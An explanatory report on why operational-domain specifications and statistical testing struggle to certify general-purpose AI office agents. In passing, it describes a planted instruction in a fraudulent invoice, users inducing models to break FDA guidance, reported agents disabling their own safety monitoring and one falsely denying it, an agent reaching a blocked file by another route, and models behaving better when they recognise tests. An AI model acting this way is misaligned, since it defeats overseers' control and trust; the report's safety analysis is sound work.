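Ryan and McDermid doubt that a written domain describes where a learned component really works. It usually does for an ordinary physical part, because engineers choose a temperature range, build the part to suit it and fit a thermometer. The operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers do and can notice when something is wrong. But a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions that make those numbers hard to classify may not be the ones a person would write down.

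Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. No sensible domain for a city car would exclude painted walls, and nothing about the weather or the light would have warned the engineers. The engineers could add painted walls to the training data, but Ryan and McDermid expect that this would close only one gap among many, and that a longer domain specification could create false confidence.

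Ryan and McDermid propose to start from the human description of the domain, train the model, and then probe it to find where it performs well. Engineers would use the gaps between the described domain and the learned one in their safety analysis. They would retrain the model only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better way to deal with it, because retraining can change the learned domain and force them to repeat the analysis. Monitoring would change too, since engineers could no longer assume that fog and rain degrade the model's performance just because they make it harder for people to see.

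This is a position paper with no experiment, and its writers are unsure whether the approach is feasible. It would require translating a model's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use. The objection is still hard to dismiss, and it is more serious for a general-purpose model. Daedalean's engineers can at least compare what the network has learned with the domain they wrote down, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has no written domain to compare it with.

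### Smaller domains with their own guards

Bloomfield and Rushby respond to unreliable perception by making domains smaller. Their preferred design pairs the learned driving system with a guard, a simpler, conventionally engineered mechanism that can override the AI. A single guard for all kinds of driving tends to intervene too often or too crudely, for example by braking hard for something harmless.

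They therefore suggest several guards, each for a "micro-ODD", a narrow situation chosen to suit one dependable sensor and one safe response. In dense traffic, a guard could use forward-looking radar to trigger emergency braking. On an open motorway, another could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the vehicle. A separate detector would recognise the current situation and select the matching guard. The manufacturer would have to show that this detector is reliable, but the detector's task is simple enough that it might not need AI.

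The proposal is a design sketch without test results. It relies on simple measurements to distinguish one driving situation from another, and on the fact that slowing down is usually safe. A few office situations are similar. For example, software can tell from an email address that a recipient works outside the company, and holding the message for approval is a safe response. It is much harder to build a conventional detector for messages that promise a customer something the company can't deliver.

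### Khlaaf's categories for general models

Khlaaf has proposed extending the ODD from cars to AI systems of every kind, including general-purpose models. She argues that without a stated domain nobody can assess such a model's risks, because it has too many applications. Her taxonomy of domains has five categories:

- application, with 17 examples such as finance, law and human health;
- users and agents, meaning the people who use, train, own or supervise the system, and those whose data it processes;
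- vector, the routes by which a hazard can arise or spread, including sensors, training data, inputs and interfaces;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and religion;
- assets, such as data, computing equipment and money.

Assessors consider every category, even those that seem risk-free, and look for hazards in the resulting scenarios. The entry on people is unusually detailed, with nine roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting the system and being accountable for it. It separates these roles because a vague promise of human oversight can hide the risks of relying on people.

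This is a good way for a company that has chosen one use to find hazards that engineers alone would miss. However, Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and the office agent already needs three: one for invoices (finance), one for contracts (law) and one for job applications, which she puts under "opportunity and livelihood". It would need a fourth if a colleague asked it to summarise a medical certificate.

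The categories are also less precise than the motorway table. An engineer can work out what to test and what to measure on the road from "at least 150 metres of visibility", but not from "finance". Khlaaf encourages users to refine the taxonomy, and she leaves calculating the likelihood of each hazard to other work. She does not claim to have found a domain for a general-purpose model as such. She thinks that starting by trying to evaluate such a model for every conceivable task would be unproductive and contrary to established safety practice.

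### Writing the office agent's domain

A company with 300 employees could still try to write a full domain for its office agent, using the motorway pilot as a pattern:

| Attribute | Motorway pilot | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Signals from known sensors | Emails, files and web pages in English, up to 100 pages each |
| Function | Keep the lane, the speed and the distance | Help with invoices, meetings, contracts and files |
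| Surroundings | Mapped motorways | The company's mail, shared drive and accounts, and the public web |
| Users | A licensed driver | 300 trained employees |
| Other parties | Drivers of motor vehicles | Customers and suppliers who write in good faith |
| Leaving the domain | The car warns the driver and slows down | The agent stops and asks a person |

Although the right-hand column looks like a specification, none of its entries defines the agent's domain of operation the way the corresponding entry defines the car's. A careful company would still be better off with it.

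### Inputs without a scale

Ordinary software can enforce the first entry by rejecting a file in French or a document of 101 pages. These limits have little to do with how difficult a task is for the agent. "Pay the attached invoice" and "Don't pay the attached invoice yet" are both short English sentences but call for opposite actions.

The number of possible inputs does not explain why specifying a domain fails for general agents. If employees used only 1,000 different words, there would be 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, possible requests of 20 words. Even if only one in 10⁴⁰ of these made sense, a tester who tried a million of the sensible ones every second would need about three million years. But a camera can produce even more different pictures, and engineers can still write a useful domain for the landing system.

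A few physical variables, such as distance and the height of the sun, account for much of how a runway looks, and engineers can vary these in steps. If the system works with 190 and 210 metres of visibility, they have some reason to expect it to work with 200. Street art shows that this reasoning can fail, but text has no comparable scale to begin with. If an assessor tests a request to pay an invoice and a request to dispute one, there is no defined range of requests between the two to which the results could extend.

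Bloomfield and Rushby give a deeper reason, drawn from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper distinguished the physical world from people's mental states and from products of thought, such as the rules of the road. Conventional sensors detect only the physical world, but most human dealings involve the other two as well. The office agent's domain should be defined by facts of these other two kinds, such as whether a payment is due, whether a file is confidential and whether an employee has authority to approve a discount.

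Aviation also has this problem to some extent. EASA accepts that engineers must describe some conditions by their meaning, particularly in computer vision, and asks experts to review these descriptions. An expert can judge whether "clear weather" includes a thin haze, and a weather station can supply evidence. But when an email says "please handle this the usual way", the evidence for what that means is in the sender's memory.

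### A function chosen by the request

Daedalean's engineers defined what their landing system had to do before they refined its domain of operation. EASA's account divides the system into four functions, such as detecting a runway and monitoring the system, and divides these into 22 smaller ones, each performed by a particular part. The domain follows from this list because the engineers know what the camera has to see.

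The office agent receives its function along with its input. When an employee writes "sort out the Hendriks complaint", the agent may have to read a contract, calculate a refund, apologise or report an injury to the insurer. Each of these tasks has a different proper domain of operation. A poorly scanned letter may be good enough for a summary that somebody will check, but not for copying a bank account number.

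Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can predict the hazards of a system built for a specific function from that function and the system's surroundings, but that for a general-purpose system they would have to consider everything people might ask of it, everywhere people might use it.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which functions it may perform. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this in medicine in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that acts as a medical device, and at the time it had authorised no language model to support clinical decisions. The researchers instructed two popular models to follow the FDA's guidance and tried to induce them to give advice that only an authorised device may give. The models readily gave it in a range of clinical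 scenarios.

The experiment does not show how often violations happen in ordinary use, since the researchers were looking for them, and newer models may follow such instructions more closely. It does show that an instruction leaves the model's underlying abilities in place. The medical models kept all their ability to give clinical advice, and only a few sentences of text limited users' access to it. A motorway pilot without a map of the city, by contrast, can't plan a route through it. Weissman and colleagues suggest that free text may be hard to constrain in a way that satisfies the regulator.

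A company can enforce the boundary better with ordinary code, as with the email sorter that may return only three labels. This works because the company can list all the sorter's correct outputs, which it cannot do for an agent that writes letters.

### Surroundings that the agent changes

An office agent rewrites the files and messages that it will later rely on, whereas an automated car affects how other drivers behave but doesn't change the lane markings.

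Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe the cycle that most agents follow. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory with the result. They point out that errors can accumulate from one cycle to the next and that some actions have irreversible effects, and that neither problem arises when a model answers a single question.

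Suppose a colleague asks the agent to tidy the shared drive. The agent merges two folders of contracts and renames the files based on their contents. One draft's new name suggests it is the signed version. A week later, another colleague asks what notice period the company agreed with a supplier, and the agent finds the draft, reads the wrong figure and puts it in an email. The supplier replies on that basis, so the wrong figure is now in the correspondence too. An assessor who tested the agent on a well-organised drive would not have seen this situation, because the agent itself created it.

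EASA's aviation guidance covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, so that the component in service is the same as the one tested. That assumption is weaker for general agents. A company can freeze an agent's model, but the agent's memory and files keep changing, and so does its behaviour.

When several agents work together, each is part of the others' environment. Al-Refai and colleagues note that one agent's actions become another's observations, and that small errors can spread from agent to agent. To specify the domain of the agent that pays invoices, the company would have to describe every document the invoice-reading agent might write, including incorrect ones.

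### New uses

The entry "300 trained employees" limits who uses the agent but not what they use it for. People find new uses for a product that can do many things, whatever its maker intends. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how such systems provide health information to patients, reports that general-purpose language models come with warnings not to use them for clinical decisions. The makers have written down an excluded use, as EASA would want, but the public increasingly uses the models for health decisions anyway.

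A company can anticipate some of this. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) sets out a method for describing a workplace before evaluating a tool for it. A team reads the organisation's policies and logs. It also interviews the people who will choose the tool, use it or feel its effects, because documents rarely show time pressure and informal workarounds. The team then writes a brief that records intended and likely uses, constraints, possible effects and open questions.

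Their worked example is a state-owned railway company with 1,000 employees that recruits controllers in 20 regions and plans to buy a tool that ranks applicants and answers recruiters' questions about them. The tool's stated use is only to rank candidates before interviews and support the recruiters. But a recruiter with too many applications may interview only the top-ranked applicants. The tool would then in effect be choosing whom to interview, although nobody had typed a forbidden request or changed any setting. If its domain were written as a list of permitted inputs, the tool would still be operating within it.

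The example is an illustration, not a trial, so we can't infer from it how many such shifts the interviews would catch. The method would probably give the office agent a much better initial domain than a table drafted by engineers. But it captures the uses that seem likely at the time of the interviews, and an employee may discover a month later that the agent is good at writing performance reviews. The law on AI relies on a similar idea, the intended purpose, and also has to deal with people finding new uses.

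### Planted messages

The company can neither enforce nor check the condition "customers and suppliers who write in good faith." Weather does not adapt to a car's limits, but a fraudster can study the agent and write a message that meets every other condition in the table. For example, the fraudster could steal a real supplier's password and use that account to send a two-page invoice in English, with an instruction to the agent in small print.

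Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with security threats like this one separately. Khlaaf describes safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. The fraudster's invoice involves both kinds of harm, because it corrupts the agent's behaviour and the agent then pays out the company's money. She suggests treating such a threat as one type of hazard in a wider safety assessment. This adds the planted message to the list of hazards but doesn't give the agent's domain of operation a boundary that keeps the message out.

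Bloomfield and Rushby recall Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter. Tay learned from what people wrote to it, and in less than a day hostile users had taught it to post racist messages, so Microsoft shut it down. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen this hazard, and suggest that developers consider how a malicious or incompetent person might behave in the same position. This is sound advice for listing attacks, but it helps less with specifying a domain, because the domain has to describe which messages are safe, and a successful attack is a message that looks safe.

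### Leaving the domain unnoticed

All these gaps would matter less if the agent reliably detected when it had left its domain. ISO 21448, the automotive standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, relies on such detection. Al-Refai and colleagues summarise its approach as defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it, and then falling back to safe behaviour. They recommend the same for agents.

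A car can detect many departures from its domain of operation with instruments independent of its driving software, such as a thermometer. For the office agent, a person or a system must judge whether "sort out the Hendriks complaint" is still within "help with invoices, meetings, contracts and files". This takes about as much understanding as the task itself. If the agent judges, it may misread the request in the same way when checking it as when carrying it out. If another model judges, the company must specify a domain for that model too.

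The judgement also has to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose that employees make 1,000 requests a week and that 10 of them fall outside the domain. A check that catches 90% of these will stop nine and miss one. If it also stops 5% of the legitimate requests by mistake, that adds about 50 false alarms:

9/(9 + 50) ≈ 15% of the stops are justified

The employee who reviews the stops will learn that nearly all of them are harmless and may begin to approve them without reading them. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of the same nuisance with guards on cars. The figures here are invented, and a better check would raise fewer false alarms. But because out-of-domain requests are rare in this example, even a check with a 1% false alarm rate would be wrong in about half of its stops.

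An agent may also reach a limit and carry on by another route. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that agents, unlike traditional automation, can create new sequences of actions and adjust their tactics as they work. Suppose the office agent needs a file for the Hendriks complaint but can't open its folder on the shared drive. An automated car that meets a closed road should stop and hand over to the driver, and the corresponding entry in the office agent's table relies on the agent doing the same. But the agent might find a copy of the file in somebody's mailbox and finish the task without asking anyone.

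OpenAI has published similar cases. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) described two cases in which agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

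An agent with broad access to a company's computers may be able to alter the software that is supposed to detect when the agent leaves its domain. With Daedalean's landing camera, the image monitor can be wrong, but the neural network cannot switch it off.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A company can also restrict an agent's actions instead of its inputs. If it removes the office agent's permission to send email, the agent still receives the same messages and requests but can no longer take any action that requires sending email.

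Many engineers would say that an agent's domain should be defined by what the agent may do. Even if nobody can list the messages it may receive, the company can still list its permitted actions. EASA's guidance calls such a list an "allocation scheme". In its example, an AI system that manages an aircraft's altitude can move the flaps and the horizontal control surfaces, set the thrust and engage the autopilot, but may not use any other function. Its tasks within the scheme can vary with the phase of flight. It might manage only the speed during the cruise, but control the flaps as well during the initial climb.

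The office agent could have a similar scheme. Suppose the accounting software lets it pay only suppliers that a person has approved, at most €500 at a time and at most ten times a day. The most it can pay out in a day is

10 × €500 = €5,000

If the accounts department reviews the payments every five working days, the agent can pay out at most €25,000 before anybody checks. The limit holds for every possible email, including a fraudulent one, as long as the agent can't change the accounting software or the list of suppliers. An assessor can test those two conditions without knowing anything about language. This limit resembles the limits on a motorway pilot more closely than anything in the table of inputs does. How much of a safety claim such permissions, monitors and filters can support depends on how engineers build them.

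A narrow product restricts the agent further. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that a medical advice system doesn't need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons, and that its designers should make it unable to. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article on AI in medicine, reports that one such narrow product, Prof. Valmed, in 2025 became the first based on a large language model to receive European approval as a moderate-risk medical device. It uses an OpenAI model to search for answers in a curated collection of guidelines and published studies. Unlike the public web, a curated collection has defined limits that an assessor can inspect.

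Approval of a narrow product is not strong evidence of how well it performs. A review cited in the same article found that 24% of 903 AI-enabled devices the FDA had approved by August 2024 had not undergone a clinical performance study. Prof. Valmed's approval also covers only that product, with its collection and stated medical use, and does not define a domain of operation for the underlying model in any other product.

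Several kinds of harm can occur within an agent's permissions. The agent can make errors within its limits, such as sending ten payments of €500 to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. Harmless steps can also combine into a harmful sequence, and an agent with eight permitted actions can arrange them in 8¹⁰ ways, more than a billion, in a ten-step task. For example, an agent that helps with payroll may have permission to read the salary file and to write to the shared drive. If it copies figures from the file to the drive, it stays within both permissions but reveals everyone's salary to everyone who can read the drive.

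Some entries on a tool list also cover much more than they appear to. "Set the flaps" describes a movement with a known range, while "Use a web browser" covers every form on every website that the agent can reach. A company can replace the browser entry with a few specific operations, such as looking up a delivery on one carrier's site. Each such replacement makes the domain clearer but the agent less general, and the company bought a general agent partly to avoid having to foresee each operation.

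The last kind of harm occurs when people act on an agent's output. An agent that is only permitted to read files and write summaries cannot send, delete or pay for anything, and an assessor could confirm this in an afternoon. But if the agent omits the termination clause from a contract summary and a manager relies on that summary when signing, the agent has still stayed within its permissions.

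## How much testing would an integrity claim need?

An office agent that stays within its permissions can still pay the wrong supplier or leave a clause out of a summary. A company might accept this if it knew such mistakes were rare enough. To find out, it could test the agent many times and count the failures. If the acceptable failure rate is very low, the agent has to pass every test, and a short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

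### Three divided by p

Suppose an item fails with probability p on each trial, and one trial has no influence on another. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who wants to claim that the true failure probability is below p needs a test that an item with failure probability p would be unlikely to pass. Let α be the risk of passing such an item by luck. Then n must be large enough that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the condition becomes

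n ≥ ln(1/α)/p

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure. At 99% confidence, the tester needs about 4.6/p trials. The 95% describes the test, not the item, and means that an item at the limit or worse would pass at most one time in 20.

An engineer could support a mild target with a few days of testing. The pressure trip in the chemical plant is allowed to fail on one demand in 100, and showing that it meets this target takes 300 trials without a failure. The filter for confidential files is allowed to fail on one in 50, which takes 150 such trials.

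For functions that run all the time, engineers count hours instead of trials, and the same formula applies. The upper limit for SIL 2 is one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the test must last 3 million hours, or 342 years. The SIL 4 limit is 100 times stricter, so the test must last about 34,000 years. If 1,000 copies run at once, the tests take four months and 34 years.

These figures assume that no failures occur during the test. If one does, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials in total to support the same claim. Good items can also fail the test. An item whose true failure rate is one-tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3/p trials.

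Few AI safety tests come with a calculation like this. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely on the proportion of passes and failures, typically without a confidence interval. Raza and colleagues do require an interval for every score in their framework for language models. They use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results to see how much the score varies. This doesn't work for rare failures, because new samples drawn from 100 clean results also contain no failures, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. The 3/n rule is more useful here because it shows that 100 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

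### Million-year tests

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this limit fails once every 10 billion hours on average, so a single copy on test would take more than a million years to fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

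The two NASA researchers then examined ways to avoid the wait. One was for developers to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but testers running ten inputs a second would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault.

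Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million executions, independently of the others, at least two fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. No practical test could confirm independence for an aircraft system, because testers would have to run the versions long enough to observe joint failures.

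In theory, if a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. Butler and Finelli did not pursue this because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. The approach suits an office agent much better, since a company may give the agent only a few hundred tasks a day while the developer can run thousands of copies in parallel. But Butler and Finelli also warned that somebody must decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than producing it, and this applies to the agent too.

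Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. An airliner's critical systems are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This requirement is reasonable, though it sounds extreme. They point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure from each system that only just met it. But testing cannot show that software meets the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of this kind had prompted the 1993 paper.

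Industries have responded differently. Under British nuclear guidelines, engineers could never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to add other protection. Aviation's software guidelines abandoned numerical targets for software errors and relied on good development practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

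### What an assessor can know beforehand

The 3/p rule treats the test as the only evidence. An assessor usually knows something about the item already, and Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics to combine that knowledge with the test. In the simplest version of their model, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)

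Here b represents the assessor's prior belief, expressed as a number of failure-free hours. An assessor with no prior knowledge sets b to zero and, after 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, should give the system an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving a million hours after the same test, the assessor would have to start with b = 999,000. Nearly all the confidence would then come from the prior belief.

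A developer's good record gives only limited support for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and the assessor knew nothing about the method before that, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no accepted measure of similarity between programs.

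Bloomfield and Rushby describe a stronger kind of prior evidence, from examining the design. Suppose assessors study a conventional system until they are 95% confident that it contains no faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, they can use Conservative Bayesian Inference to justify expecting about 10n more hours without failure. In the first year, when only a few copies are in service, operators might need confidence for 100,000 hours of operation, which takes 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. The first year's failure-free operation then supports confidence in the second year, when more copies are running.

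This method is of little use for a general-purpose model. It starts from a substantial probability that the system has no faults, but developers routinely publish test scores that show their models making errors. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider it infeasible at present to understand a learned model's inner workings as well as the method requires. Without that understanding, the only evidence left is tests and accumulated experience. They report that Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to extending confidence year by year on that evidence alone.

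### A billion conversations a week

For a chatbot or an agent, the natural trial is a conversation or a task. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) converts a failure probability into a number of incidents by multiplying it by the volume of use. For a service that handles a billion conversations a week, the results are:

| Claimed limit | Clean conversations needed at 95% confidence | Failures a week that the limit still permits |
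|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

A thousand failures a week may be tolerable if each gives someone a wrong cinema time, but not if each recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. To support the limit in the last row, the tester would need to run as many conversations as the whole service handles in three weeks and find no failures.

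Generating the three million conversations for the middle row would cost only $30,000, assuming a price of one cent each. But at one minute each, a person would need 50,000 hours to judge them all, or nearly 30 working years.

The number of failures also depends on what counts as one. The stress-testing paper reports its results under three definitions. The narrowest includes only harmful replies, the next adds any reply where the model should have refused but did not, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer who claims one failure in a million has to say which definition applies.

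The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, that the item does not change, and that the judge recognises failures. All four assumptions are harder to satisfy for a general-purpose model, though not equally.

### Repeated trials and repeated errors

Testers often run each prompt several times because a language model chooses its words partly by chance, but those runs are not independent evidence. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) reports object-detection tests in which models listed the objects in a picture. Between 76% and 99% of a model's misses recurred in every repeated call. The 3/p rule rests on a binomial model with one common probability, which did not fit the data for any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

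*Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) found the same pattern in a small model that reads computer screens. On new screens, 93.2% of its errors were on elements it had misread before, although those elements made up only 36% of what it read.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. If testers run each prompt k times and the results for one prompt have a correlation of ρ, they should divide the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With five runs for each prompt and a correlation of 0.8, three million trials are worth

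3,000,000/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 714,000 independent ones

Testers can avoid the loss by using each prompt only once and drawing the prompts at random from real use. The formula then holds even if every failure is systematic, because the prompts are chosen at random. Failures in service will still come in clusters. If the model misreads one bank's new statement format, thousands of customers may run into the problem in the same week.

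Adding a second model raises the same problem as the 27 program versions, because the two models' failures are not independent. *From Seeing to Reporting* also asked models to click on a given item in a picture. When one of them, GPT-6.1, made an error, a second call to the same model chose the same wrong point 83% of the time. A different model chose it 39% of the time. The second model is a useful check, but multiplying the two failure rates would make the pair look much safer than it is.

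### The mix of real requests

An operational profile is the probability distribution of a system's inputs and situations in real use. The 3/p rule applies only to the profile the testers drew their trials from. Littlewood and Strigini insisted that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another.

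An invented example shows how much a model's failure rate can change with the mix of requests. Suppose a model fails on one contract request in 100,000 and never fails on anything else. In the developer's tests, 1% of requests concern contracts, so the overall failure rate is one in 10 million. The model has a 74% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure, and the developer can then claim a limit of one in a million. At a law firm where half of the requests concern contracts, the same model fails once in 200,000 requests. That is five times the claimed limit, although the test and the arithmetic were both correct.

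Yu and colleagues show the effect of the mix of requests with figures for an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those with hateful or toxic content, so it failed about twice as often in the second category. They then weighted these failure rates by how often each kind of request appeared in a collection of real conversations. Self-harm failures came to about one in 90,000 of all requests and hateful-content failures to one in 15,000, a sixfold difference. Most of the benchmarks they reviewed have no such weighting, and 81% test only for risks that the designers defined in advance.

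A company can estimate the profile of an existing product by sampling its own logs, and an email sorter's profile may stay fairly steady for months. A general-purpose model has a different profile for each customer, and each profile changes as people discover new uses. Emails written to mislead an agent fit none of these profiles.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pressure sensor, which behaves the same way on a test bench as in a plant, a language model can pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an unrealistic company name or a temptation placed too conveniently. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one sample from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would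 rate the test sample as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to break rules covertly. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers varied this awareness and found that models acted covertly less often when they had it. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

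A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the 3/p rule more seriously than an inaccurate profile does. If the profile has too few contract requests, testers can add more. But if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, even three million recognisable tests cannot show how it behaves outside them. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests in a copy of the company's systems, but the copy must then include realistic files, colleagues who reply, and payments that appear to go through.

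### New versions and imperfect judges

A count of clean trials applies to only one version of the item. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair resets the count, because the repair may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. A company that rents a model over the internet may not know that the version has changed. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports that its tests used a web service whose model versions and hidden instructions could change without notice, so nobody can repeat the tests exactly. Many providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, which largely solves this problem for the model but not for the agent's files and memory.

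Developers can also make judging more manageable by using another language model as the judge in place of 30 years of human reading. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, compared its automated judge with three human annotators. The judge agreed with their majority on about 90% of the sampled items, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

Suppose a judge catches a share s of all failures, and its misses are random. A clean run of n trials then supports an upper limit of 3/(n × s) on the failure rate. At s = 0.9, the tester needs 3.3 million conversations instead of 3 million. False alarms add more work. If the judge wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000, people must review about 3,000 of every 3 million conversations, but if it flags one in ten, they must review about 300,000.

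The main danger is a kind of failure that the judge never recognises, because no number of further trials would expose it. In the Japanese casebook's example of a bank chatbot, the judge gave full marks to advice that the bank's rules forbid. Human answer keys can be wrong too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

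### How consistent current models are

Current models make errors often enough that testers seldom have a long error-free run to analyse. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts. When a model had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every group of questions at least some of the time. Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

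The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in four attempts, so these results are not failure rates for ordinary use. They do show that one correct answer is weak evidence about the next attempt. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on satellite images, found similar inconsistency. It tested each model three times on 226 questions, and each of the six leading models answered between 11 and 28 of them correctly on only one or two of the three passes.

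Researchers who study psychological tests ask separately whether a person who retakes a test gets the same result and whether two versions of the test agree. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies both ideas to AI and argues that a benchmark with unstable results cannot predict behaviour even in the narrow setting it covers.

Rabanser and colleagues built a fuller set of measures, with twelve metrics in four groups:

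| Group | What evaluators measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end in the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much success remains after tool faults, changes in data format or a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures, and a score that combines both |
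| Safety | How many tasks the agent completes without breaking a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The metric for consistent results is the average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks, where s is the success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds on all five runs of a task scores 1. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because the metric is designed to measure consistency separately from ability.

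The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over that period. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many still failed when someone reworded the request. The newest models estimated their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

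Because an average can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement. Their experiments were not meant to support an integrity level and were too small to do so. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, so even a perfect record could not support a failure-rate limit below about 2.3%, and correcting for the repeated tasks would raise that limit.

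### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Testers of a language model, unlike testers of a valve, can see how close it came to failing. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, so even when the model answers safely, testers may find that a dangerous answer had a one in 10,000 chance.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. A score measures how near an input is to causing the failure, and the method multiplies the probabilities of passing from each level of the score to the next. If one input in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six levels, the failure probability is

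(1/10)⁶ = 1 in a million

With 1,000 samples at each level, the tester needs about 6,000 samples instead of millions. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while the model is writing. The model starts many answers, and at intervals the method shifts the sampling budget to the unfinished answers whose internal signals suggest that a failure is near. This was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling in the paper's safety tests.

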